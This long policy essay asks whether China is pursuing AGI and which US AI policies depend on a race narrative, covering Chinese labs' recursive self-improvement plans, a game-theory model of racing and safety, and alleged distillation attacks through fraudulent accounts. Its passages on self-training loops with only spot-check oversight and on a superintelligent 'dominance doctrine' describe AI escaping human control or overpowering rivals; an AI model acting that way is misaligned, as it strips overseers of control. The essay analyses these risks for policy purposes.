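# What follows for US policy if China is not pursuing AGI

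## What does it mean to say that China is not pursuing AGI?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, many American executives and officials have described the two countries as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. They have cited this race to argue for faster development, lighter regulation and limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Many specialists on China think the description fits only the United States. In their judgement, China's leaders want AI mainly for use in factories, hospitals, offices and export industries, and are not pursuing AGI as a goal. If the specialists are right, some American policies lose part of their justification. Which ones depends on what "not pursuing AGI" means,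 and people who make the claim often mean different things.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard than most, requiring an AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. No definition comes with an agreed test, and a few writers maintain that AGI already exists. The term therefore works better as a name for an ambition than for a milestone that two governments could see each other reach.

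Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and frogs or fieldmice. An AGI could do the job of an engineer or a civil servant, while a superintelligence could, on some accounts, overcome a rival state's defences. Much of the fear in national-security circles is about that ability.

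Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems take over the work of AI research. They write the code, generate the training data, run the experiments and tune the computers on which models run. This produces a more capable model, which does the same work better, and the cycle repeats. The process might lead to AGI, or from AGI to superintelligence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow 2026) recounts that the British mathematician Jack Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a runaway version of it 61 years ago. The usual inference is that whoever starts the cycle first will gain a lead that others cannot close. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes it as the dominant working theory in leading American laboratories of how AGI will come about. The process comes in degrees. A laboratory whose models write most of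 its code has already automated part of the cycle, even if people still choose the research questions and check the results.

Official terms in both the US and China can mislead. In September 2026 President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use it in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it in law, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry had already said it respected the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). An American official who now speaks of leading in super intelligence may only mean leading in AI, while researchers still use the single word "superintelligence" in its older, stronger sense. The Chinese phrase for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also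 ambiguous because it can mean general-purpose AI. Qian thinks readers could safely assume this milder meaning in official usage in 2017 but no longer can.

### Four claims in one sentence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of the most capable AI, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on China's AI strategy, gave the fullest statement of the assessment in The Wire China in September 2025. They argued that the race to AGI is real but that American companies are running it against each other and using fear of a Chinese AGI to fend off regulation. Kyle Chan reached a related conclusion in *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026). He writes that Chinese developers compete over efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines, and that most of them talk much less than Americans do about AGI as a turning point in history. VandeHei's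 *Inside China's mind on AI* (Axios, September 2026) contrasts a Chinese government set on control and widespread use with an America set on reaching superintelligence first.

These writers agree in their general direction more than in what they assert. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write chiefly about the leadership, its advisers and state spending, Chan about companies, and VandeHei about what the regime wants and fears. At least four claims go by the one sentence "China is not pursuing AGI":

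- The Chinese state runs no crash programme to build AGI.
- China's leaders do not hold AGI as a goal.
- Chinese companies are not trying to build AGI.
- China lacks the means to build AGI for now.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a private firm can pursue AGI with investors' money even if the government does not, and leaders who badly want AGI can lack enough chips.

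### A state crash programme

A crash programme to build AGI, on the model of the Manhattan Project, would gather money, chips and researchers under state direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment of that kind. The state put its effort into spreading AI through the economy, under its AI Plus programme, and into supplying firms of all sizes with data and the specialised computing power that AI needs. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, continues the pattern. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in it, about five times as many as half a decade earlier, and a full chapter on computing power. But the goal he draws from the plan is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030.

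When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing restricted imports to give priority to China's own chip industry, as Chan notes. Leaders in a hurry to reach AGI would more probably have bought every chip on offer. The decision is therefore evidence against a crash programme, but it does not settle whether China is pursuing AGI, because leaders who expected a long contest might have made the same choice.

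State money does reach people who want to build AGI, including those at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published work on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a self-evolving closed loop and reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian sees a bottom-up movement in which scientists justify AGI research in the terms officials use for AI adoption. These efforts do not amount to a Manhattan Project. Open sources cannot rule out a secret one, but a programme big enough to matter would need more chips than Chinese developers say they have.

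### What the leaders want

Evidence about the leaders' own aims is thinner, because it consists mostly of plans, speeches and the opinions of their advisers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. They also wrote that it was unclear whether the top leaders thought AGI desirable, and that those leaders had not made it a national priority or target.

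In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a set of interviews with China specialists, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave a similar account. He said Xi Jinping sees AI as an enabler for a huge number of industries. Unlike Americans, Chinese leaders don't fit each new result into a story about how close AGI is. Their public worries also differ. In September the country's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned of AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare" that could endanger political and ideological security. VandeHei reads this as fear of AI turning against the regime.

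The March 2026 plan complicates the matter because in it the government calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so Qian no longer accepts the milder translation. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, however, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will be decisive. China's leaders did hear from someone who thinks about AGI in April 2025, when Zheng Nanning briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. Zheng, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, conceives of AGI as machines that perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world.

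Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote half a year before the plan came out. Since then, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has published a warning about an intelligence explosion, and Thompson found in September 2026 that experts were becoming less certain. No public statement shows that Xi has either adopted AGI as an aim or ruled it out, and "exploring" it keeps the option open with little commitment.

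### What the companies want

The assessment that China is not pursuing AGI does not hold for all Chinese companies. The clearest counterexample is DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, held a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, and *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) describes him as pursuing an ultimate goal in AI over short-term gains. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line to AGI, which excludes video generation and 3D graphics, and that products for consumers and businesses are by-products of the research. He described progress in stages: models that reason step by step, then agents that carry out tasks, which is the present stage, then models that keep learning after training, with robots last. He expects a model that keeps learning to be able to develop its own next version.

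The gist of the transcript is probably sound, but individual figures are less reliable. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), in China's *National Business Daily*, reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. An editors' note in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), on the business site Huxiu, cautions that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the text, which was produced with speech-recognition software and AI editing and does not identify the speakers.

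Eddie Wu is the other exception Chan names, and a large one, because he is the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's main cloud providers. In Qian's summary, Wu argues that AI cannot keep improving itself by learning only from a fixed stock of human writing. He thinks it must also interact with the physical world, where each interaction gives it something new to learn from, and that after enough cycles it will reach an intelligence that surpasses its own training.

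Others came forward during 2026, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, put the most ambitious plan in writing. In September it announced a sale of shares and convertible bonds that it expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion after costs, and its notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange included a plan for "fully self-training" models. *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, an article on the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that Zhipu defines the phrase as a loop of recursive self-improvement in which each new model in its GLM series trains inside environments that the previous one built. Models would produce and filter their own training data, partly by playing against one another and reviewing one another's answers, with people making spot checks. Agents would collect real-world tasks, attempt them and write the programs that verify the results. Models would also help rewrite the software that training runs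 on. Roughly 60% of the money is for this work, the next foundation model and computing infrastructure combined, so the share for self-improvement alone is unknown.

Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie calls recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warns of new risks to human oversight. Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's models, told an audience of policymakers and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year, Chow reports. Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson. Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most observers acknowledge, and calls himself an outlier in this view.

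Executives talk about AGI to please investors, so their statements deserve some skepticism. Z.ai's chief executive gave one much-quoted interview on it just before the company's stock-market listing. A notice on the use of proceeds is harder to dismiss, since investors can hold the company to it. Qian reports that many AI governance researchers in China still consider DeepSeek, and now perhaps Z.ai, the only laboratories pursuing AGI. But a company's silence about AGI is no more reliable as evidence than its claims to be pursuing it. MiniMax's Chinese peers regard it as a purely commercial firm, and in February 2026 it claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, without mentioning recursive self-improvement. Automating its own programming makes commercial sense for a company whatever it believes about AGI.

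Many Chinese researchers also mean something different by AGI. They expect it to come from models that take in sight and sound, simulate how the physical world responds, and learn through robots. Qian thinks this feedback loop would take far longer to close than one made only of software, and notes that the theory suits a country with few advanced chips and a strong manufacturing base. Americans who listen for talk of a sudden intelligence explosion driven by software will hear little of it, and may conclude too readily that China is not pursuing AGI.

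Part of the motive is defensive. In a September blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu argued that rival firms would build the same systems whatever he did, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He added that he did not want the American company Anthropic to control AGI. The post is his own view, which DeepSeek has not endorsed, but it suggests that some of the Chinese effort is a response to the American one.

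### Means

Whether China has the means to build AGI is a separate question from whether anyone there wants to. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the leaked transcript, Liang said DeepSeek has compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and put the lag behind the United States at 12 to 18 months. VandeHei reports a lag of about half a year. Chan expects Chinese developers to trail on compute for the foreseeable future unless US export controls or China's chip industry change significantly.

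China's chip industry deserves the closest attention. In September, Zhipu took two weeks to move one of its models from a first run on Chinese-made AI chips to full public service on a cluster of more than 100,000 of them. 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* reports that an AI agent did much of the tuning, throughput rose 3.2-fold, and the cost per unit of output came close to that on mainstream Nvidia hardware. Tang described the result as a minimal loop of models improving the systems that serve them, and said full recursive self-improvement was still far away. But the cluster was running a finished model for users. Training a new one demands more of the chips and the links between them, and Zhipu has not shown that this cluster can do it.

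American export controls partly caused the shortage, so citing the shortage as a reason to drop the controls is circular.

### AGI without superintelligence

In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) suggested in November how to reconcile the companies' talk with the assessment. His impression is that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. This means they take seriously the prospect of AI that can do most of what people do, but take much less seriously the prospect of AI that far surpasses people. Tencent's chief AI scientist, whom Thibodeau cites, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which makes it sound like ordinary engineering.

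The distinction matters in Washington because the most alarming American argument for racing is about superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Sheehan paraphrased him to Thompson, holds that a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States in permanent subservience. Sheehan doubts this, and says that nuclear-security specialists have a hard time accepting it. Even if Bessent is right, his argument is a reason to build superintelligence first only if China is trying to build it, or would arrive at it without trying. A Chinese firm that wants AGI in order to sell cheap software agents is a serious commercial competitor, but it is not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues make the same distinction when they conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

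The difficulty is that China could reach AGI without trying to. Recursive self-improvement does not depend on what its operators expect, so a laboratory that automates its research to save time and wages could end up with a system far more capable than it had planned for. It might also be less prepared to keep control of that system than a laboratory that had been aiming for AGI. Chorzempa describes the Chinese laboratories as fast followers, developers that stay close behind the leader by learning from it. He says they expect to rely on American work on security and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

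Thibodeau offers only an impression, and warns that the range of respectable opinion can shift quickly. Wu's forecast of an intelligence that surpasses its own training already fits poorly with that impression. So does *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 Yicai Global column by Yang Yanqing and An Xu. It describes the world's leading research institutions and technology companies as turning from AGI towards superintelligence, although that group may not include Chinese firms.

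### The four versions compared

The confidence levels below are judgements based on evidence up to December 2026. "Frontier" means the most capable models at a given time and the work of surpassing them.

| Version of the claim | Confidence it deserves | US choices it could bear on |
|---|---|---|
| The state runs no crash programme | High for an open programme, fairly high for a secret one of any size | Whether to launch an American crash programme; how fast to push the frontier |
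| The leaders do not hold AGI as a goal | Moderate, and lower since the March 2026 plan | Whether to seek agreements with Beijing; how to divide effort between the frontier and adoption at home and abroad |
| Companies are not trying to build AGI | Low; DeepSeek and Zhipu state the opposite | How well to guard American models against copying; how far to slow down alone |
| China lacks the means for now | Fairly high, but dependent on chip supply | How long a slowdown could safely last; whether to keep chip export controls |

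## Which US policies rest on the belief that China is racing?

American officials have cited a race with China to argue for a crash programme, lighter regulation, faster construction and a refusal to slow down. Some of these policies would make little sense if China were not racing to AGI, while others would make as much sense as before. The way to tell them apart is to check which of the stated reasons for each policy would still hold without a race.

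The supposition is only that the Chinese state is not pursuing AGI. A policy can still rest on China's army, its exports, its use of AI in industry, or companies such as DeepSeek that want AGI for themselves. The test also covers only the reasons people give in public, which may not be the ones that moved them, so a policy can keep its votes even if its best public argument fails. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

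### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission advises Congress, and its 12 members approved the report unanimously. They defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. They wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the supplies these companies need to get the Pentagon's highest priority rating, "DX", which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

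The Commission's reason was that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those that favour the first mover, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". Its summary findings on Chinese AI cover economic growth and military uses such as unmanned systems, data processing and cognitive warfare, but mention no Chinese AGI programme. Those findings support competing with China in AI, but they do not show that anyone in Beijing was in the race to AGI that the Commission wanted Congress to win.

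If China is not racing to build AGI, the programme loses its main justification. AGI might still bring large benefits to the country that builds it first, but American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build it. The DX rating would be especially hard to defend, because it could put data centers ahead of orders for weapons meant to deter China's existing army.

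### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", opens by declaring that "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The prize in this race is different from the one the Commission described. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", the White House wrote, and will gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan never uses the terms AGI or superintelligence.

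The omission fits what Trump's advisers were saying. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. If China's leaders want AI for their factories and export markets, they are competing for much the same prize as the White House.

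Large parts of the plan would be worth considering even if nobody in China were working on AGI. The White House argued that slow adoption in big organisations was limiting the benefits of AI more than any shortage of models was. It proposed research into how models work and tests of how useful they are for cyberattacks and weapons development. It also wanted American companies to sell complete AI systems to allies.

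The White House's demand for "the most powerful AI systems in the world" is harder to assess. If China is not pursuing AGI, there are still commercial and military reasons for the demand, but there is less reason to hurry. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks what would happen to put the winner in a categorically different position if both countries reached AGI six months apart. He suspects the United States may be pursuing the wrong goal, and notes that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. Competition for markets has no end point, but it can still reward speed, because customers who have built on one supplier's technology are slow to switch.

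### Safety rules and state laws

Politicians have often invoked the race with China to oppose AI regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the moratorium. The Senate removed the measure that summer after Senator Ted Cruz failed to advance a compromise, Construction Dive reports. In September Cruz was still arguing that beating China must take priority over regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

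In December Trump promised an executive order instead. He wrote that the country needed "only One Rulebook" to keep its lead, in a post quoted in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. He has also argued that China could gain ground by moving faster and setting lower barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*.

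Trump's case mixes two arguments. The first is that following 50 sets of state rules is expensive for companies, whatever China does. That is a good reason for one national standard, but a strict standard would solve the problem as well as a lax one. The second is that any rule that slows American developers helps China. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says this argument rests on a belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk.

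A month can be worth that much only if a rival is about to reach a decisive capability. If China is not racing to AGI, a month of safety testing means losing some sales and perhaps some military advantage. Legislators can weigh those losses against the harm the testing might prevent, as they do with medicines and aircraft. They may still find a particular rule too burdensome. Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025, that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, would deserve consideration even without competition from China.

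The belief that China regulates lightly is also doubtful. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that China's government had been working on a general AI law since 2023 and that its leaders had proposed an oversight system for AI security in 2024. They complained that American policymakers were hearing instead that China had little intention to regulate.

Abiri thinks deregulation would fail even if China were racing. Abiri argues that it makes strategic sense only if technological leads last, rules slow innovation, and going faster makes the country safer. As evidence that leads don't last, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That evidence is now dated, and in 2026 VandeHei and Liang estimated that the United States still had a short lead. Much of the research Abiri cites on whether rules slow innovation concerns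 environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

Belief in a race can also lead to more regulation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that this belief ties AI to national security, which encourages the government to shut out foreign suppliers and even to review and license American models. People who oppose such licensing have their own reason to ask whether the race is real.

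### Data centers and power

The White House justified fast approval of data centers by arguing that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China quickly expanded its grid, and that AI dominance depended on changing this. It proposed new exemptions from environmental review, looser air and water rules, and the use of federal land.

Much of the case does not depend on AGI. The White House cited rising demand from electrification, and an unreliable grid is a problem for hospitals and steelworks too. Data centers have paying customers and create construction jobs. China's advantage in electricity would also help it run AI across its economy, whatever its leaders think about AGI. The size of that advantage is disputed. Fox News reports that Trump rejected a *Wall Street Journal* account in which China had more than double America's generating capacity.

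The case for overriding local objections to AI projects weakens if no rival is close to building AI that would give it a decisive advantage. A town that worries about its water can then expect officials to weigh that concern against ordinary economic benefits. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) argues that the "myth" of a race gives technology companies free rein at the expense of their neighbours. "Myth" is too strong, since both countries are investing heavily. The administration has already accepted one condition on AI companies, which must "build, bring, or buy" their own power under its Ratepayer Protection Pledge so that households do not pay for it, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*.

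### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called on the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the proposal a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

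If China is not racing, this reason no longer holds if winning means reaching AGI first, but some of it remains if winning means leading the market. Even then, a lead makes a short delay less risky, and Trump has said that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot".

Trump also gave a reason for rejecting a slowdown that is unrelated to China. He called dire warnings about AI exaggerated and said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, 2026). Someone who holds these views could accept everything the China specialists say and still see no point in slowing down. Advocates of a slowdown therefore have to win the argument about AI's dangers as well as the one about China.

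The policies fall into three groups:

| Effect of supposing that China is not racing to AGI | Policies | Reasons that remain |
|---|---|---|
| They lose their main reason | The Commission's crash programme; rejecting any safety rule that costs time | Possible benefits of early AGI; the ordinary cost of compliance |
| They keep a reason of another kind | Building the most powerful models; a single national rulebook; fast approval of data centers; refusing a slowdown | Sales and military uses; the cost of 50 sets of rules; jobs and demand for computing; a belief that the dangers are exaggerated |
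| They never depended on the race | Adoption at home; exports to allies; repairing the grid; research on how models work; testing for dangerous abilities | All the main ones |

Chip export controls do not fit neatly into one row, because their defenders have offered both AGI and conventional military power as reasons.

### How companies spread the argument

Americans began to fear losing an AI race after China's State Council published a document in 2017 saying it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began using this fear to their advantage. In a 2026 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how the technology industry has invoked the race to seek military partnerships, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls. One of the co-authors summarised the findings for Transformer, with many examples.

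In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission for the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in its requests for faster data center construction and freer use of copyrighted material in training. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they think would give China an advantage.

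Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in an earlier paper, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Companies often used the story to their advantage, but the evidence that they persuaded anyone is weaker. Several of the officials who designed the first chip controls came from research institutes, and the companies disagree about policy. Anthropic wants tighter controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, and each says its policy is how America wins. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. It also discloses that its main funder has backed think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's approach to China.

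Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake in AI, and soon afterwards started an investment fund now said to manage over $1.5 billion. His profits are no evidence for or against his warning, which can be judged on its reasoning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such warnings, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, recursive self-improvement gives the leader in AI an advantage over its rivals. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable a rival's power to retaliate, and can then neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The doctrine also assumes that the leader stays in control of its own superintelligence.

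An advocate's interests matter more when listeners cannot check the claim. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could find no sign of such a project.

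The assessment that China is not pursuing AGI contradicts claims like Altman's. It weakens Aschenbrenner's case less, because his case never depended on China already racing. He expected the Communist Party to eventually recognise AGI's importance, and to become a formidable competitor if it mobilised. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could make Beijing feel compelled to join one.

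## Is there a reason to race a rival that is not racing?

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less caution, than one otherwise would, in order to get there before a rival. Many people who favour it accept that haste makes accidents more likely, but think that losing would be worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
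2. The rival is close behind and is trying to get there first.
3. A win for the rival would be worse than the extra risk of an accident that comes with haste.
4. Going faster makes a win for one's own side much more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the view in similar steps in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. They add the condition that AGI is feasible soon, and their premise about the rival is broader, so it also covers a rival that is likely to race in the future.

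The assessment that China is not pursuing AGI contradicts half of the second premise, namely that China is trying to build it. The other half still holds, because Chinese developers are only months behind. The assessment does not affect the first premise, which is about what the technology can do.

The third premise also still holds, but it matters less, because a bad outcome justifies less risk when it is unlikely. Suppose that a Chinese victory would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe, and that racing adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by more than ten points. It might do that if the chance was 40% to begin with, but it couldn't if the chance was only 5% because China was hardly trying. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison applies with any others.

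If China is not pursuing AGI, that weakens the fourth premise most, because the United States could also get there first at a moderate pace. Speed could still help if China might reach AGI without aiming for it or might start racing later, and the argument now rests mainly on those two possibilities.

### How a close rival makes the leader less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of what a race does to safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

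- Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards the other team. If *e* is 0, it does not mind who succeeds. If *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

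The outcome also depends on whether the teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or not even that. The first case fits the United States and China best, since outsiders can test most of the models that either country releases.

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a gap, Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. Its AI would then work with probability just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower therefore gains by cutting corners whenever *s* − Δ > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader has to hold its own safety down to Δ/*e*, unless Δ/*e* is 1 or more, in which case it can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues report this result.

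If hostility is 0.5 and the rival is close, with a gap of 0.1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 could be beaten by a follower with a level just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.3, so the follower would lower its safety to win. The leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.2 before the follower no longer gains by doing this, and the chance of disaster is then 80%. With a distant rival, at a gap of 0.4, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8.

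| Follower | Gap | Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Distant | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Close, but does not mind who wins | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The gap is a difference in score and does not convert to months. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1, so a gap of 0.1 is a tenth of that gain.

The last row comes closest to the assessment. Armstrong and colleagues assume all teams are equally hostile, but the calculation above uses only the follower's hostility. How safe the leader can be without losing therefore depends on whether China would cut corners to prevent an American victory, not on how much Washington fears a Chinese one. At a gap of 0.1, a leader that mistakes an indifferent follower for a hostile one needlessly accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The Allies made a similar mistake in wartime,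 when their fear of a German atomic bomb outlasted any serious German effort to build one.

Knowing about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster in the model. For two teams with a hostility of 0.5 and capabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own, about 56% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would win, so it has more reason to make one than a team that doesn't know where it stands.

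These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the teams compete only once, that every precaution slows a team down, and that an indifferent follower never becomes hostile. The model supports the narrower conclusion that the danger comes from a follower that is both close behind and determined to win. China is close behind, but according to the assessment, its government is not determined to win.

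### What a fast follower can copy

Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability at the start, so the teams in their model don't learn from each other. Chinese laboratories do learn from American ones. If a fast follower is always six months behind, and American companies reach some dangerous capability in January 2029 instead of January 2030, the follower reaches it in July 2029 instead of July 2030. Racing has then brought the danger forward by a year, and the American lead is still six months.

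A defender of racing can answer that a six-month lead is worth more when progress is faster, because the leader's models improve more in that time. That could matter a good deal in a military contest. But the argument holds only if the follower stays six months behind, and better copying can shorten that delay.

The copying in dispute is distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American laboratories object when competitors distil theirs. In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

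Eleven days later, Anthropic made a longer accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and it attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By this count, MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, copied far more than DeepSeek, the firm most openly committed to AGI. Copying saves money whether or not the copier wants AGI, so it would continue even if the assessment were correct.

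When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. The faster American companies release better models, the more a follower like MiniMax has to learn from. Anthropic competes with these firms and used the episode to argue for export controls, so it is not a neutral source. Its post also describes the evidence without including the underlying records.

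Other accusations have been harder to assess. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Within hours, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

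By the end of September, OpenAI had said that it disrupted a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models and that people associated with Moonshot were behind part of it. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

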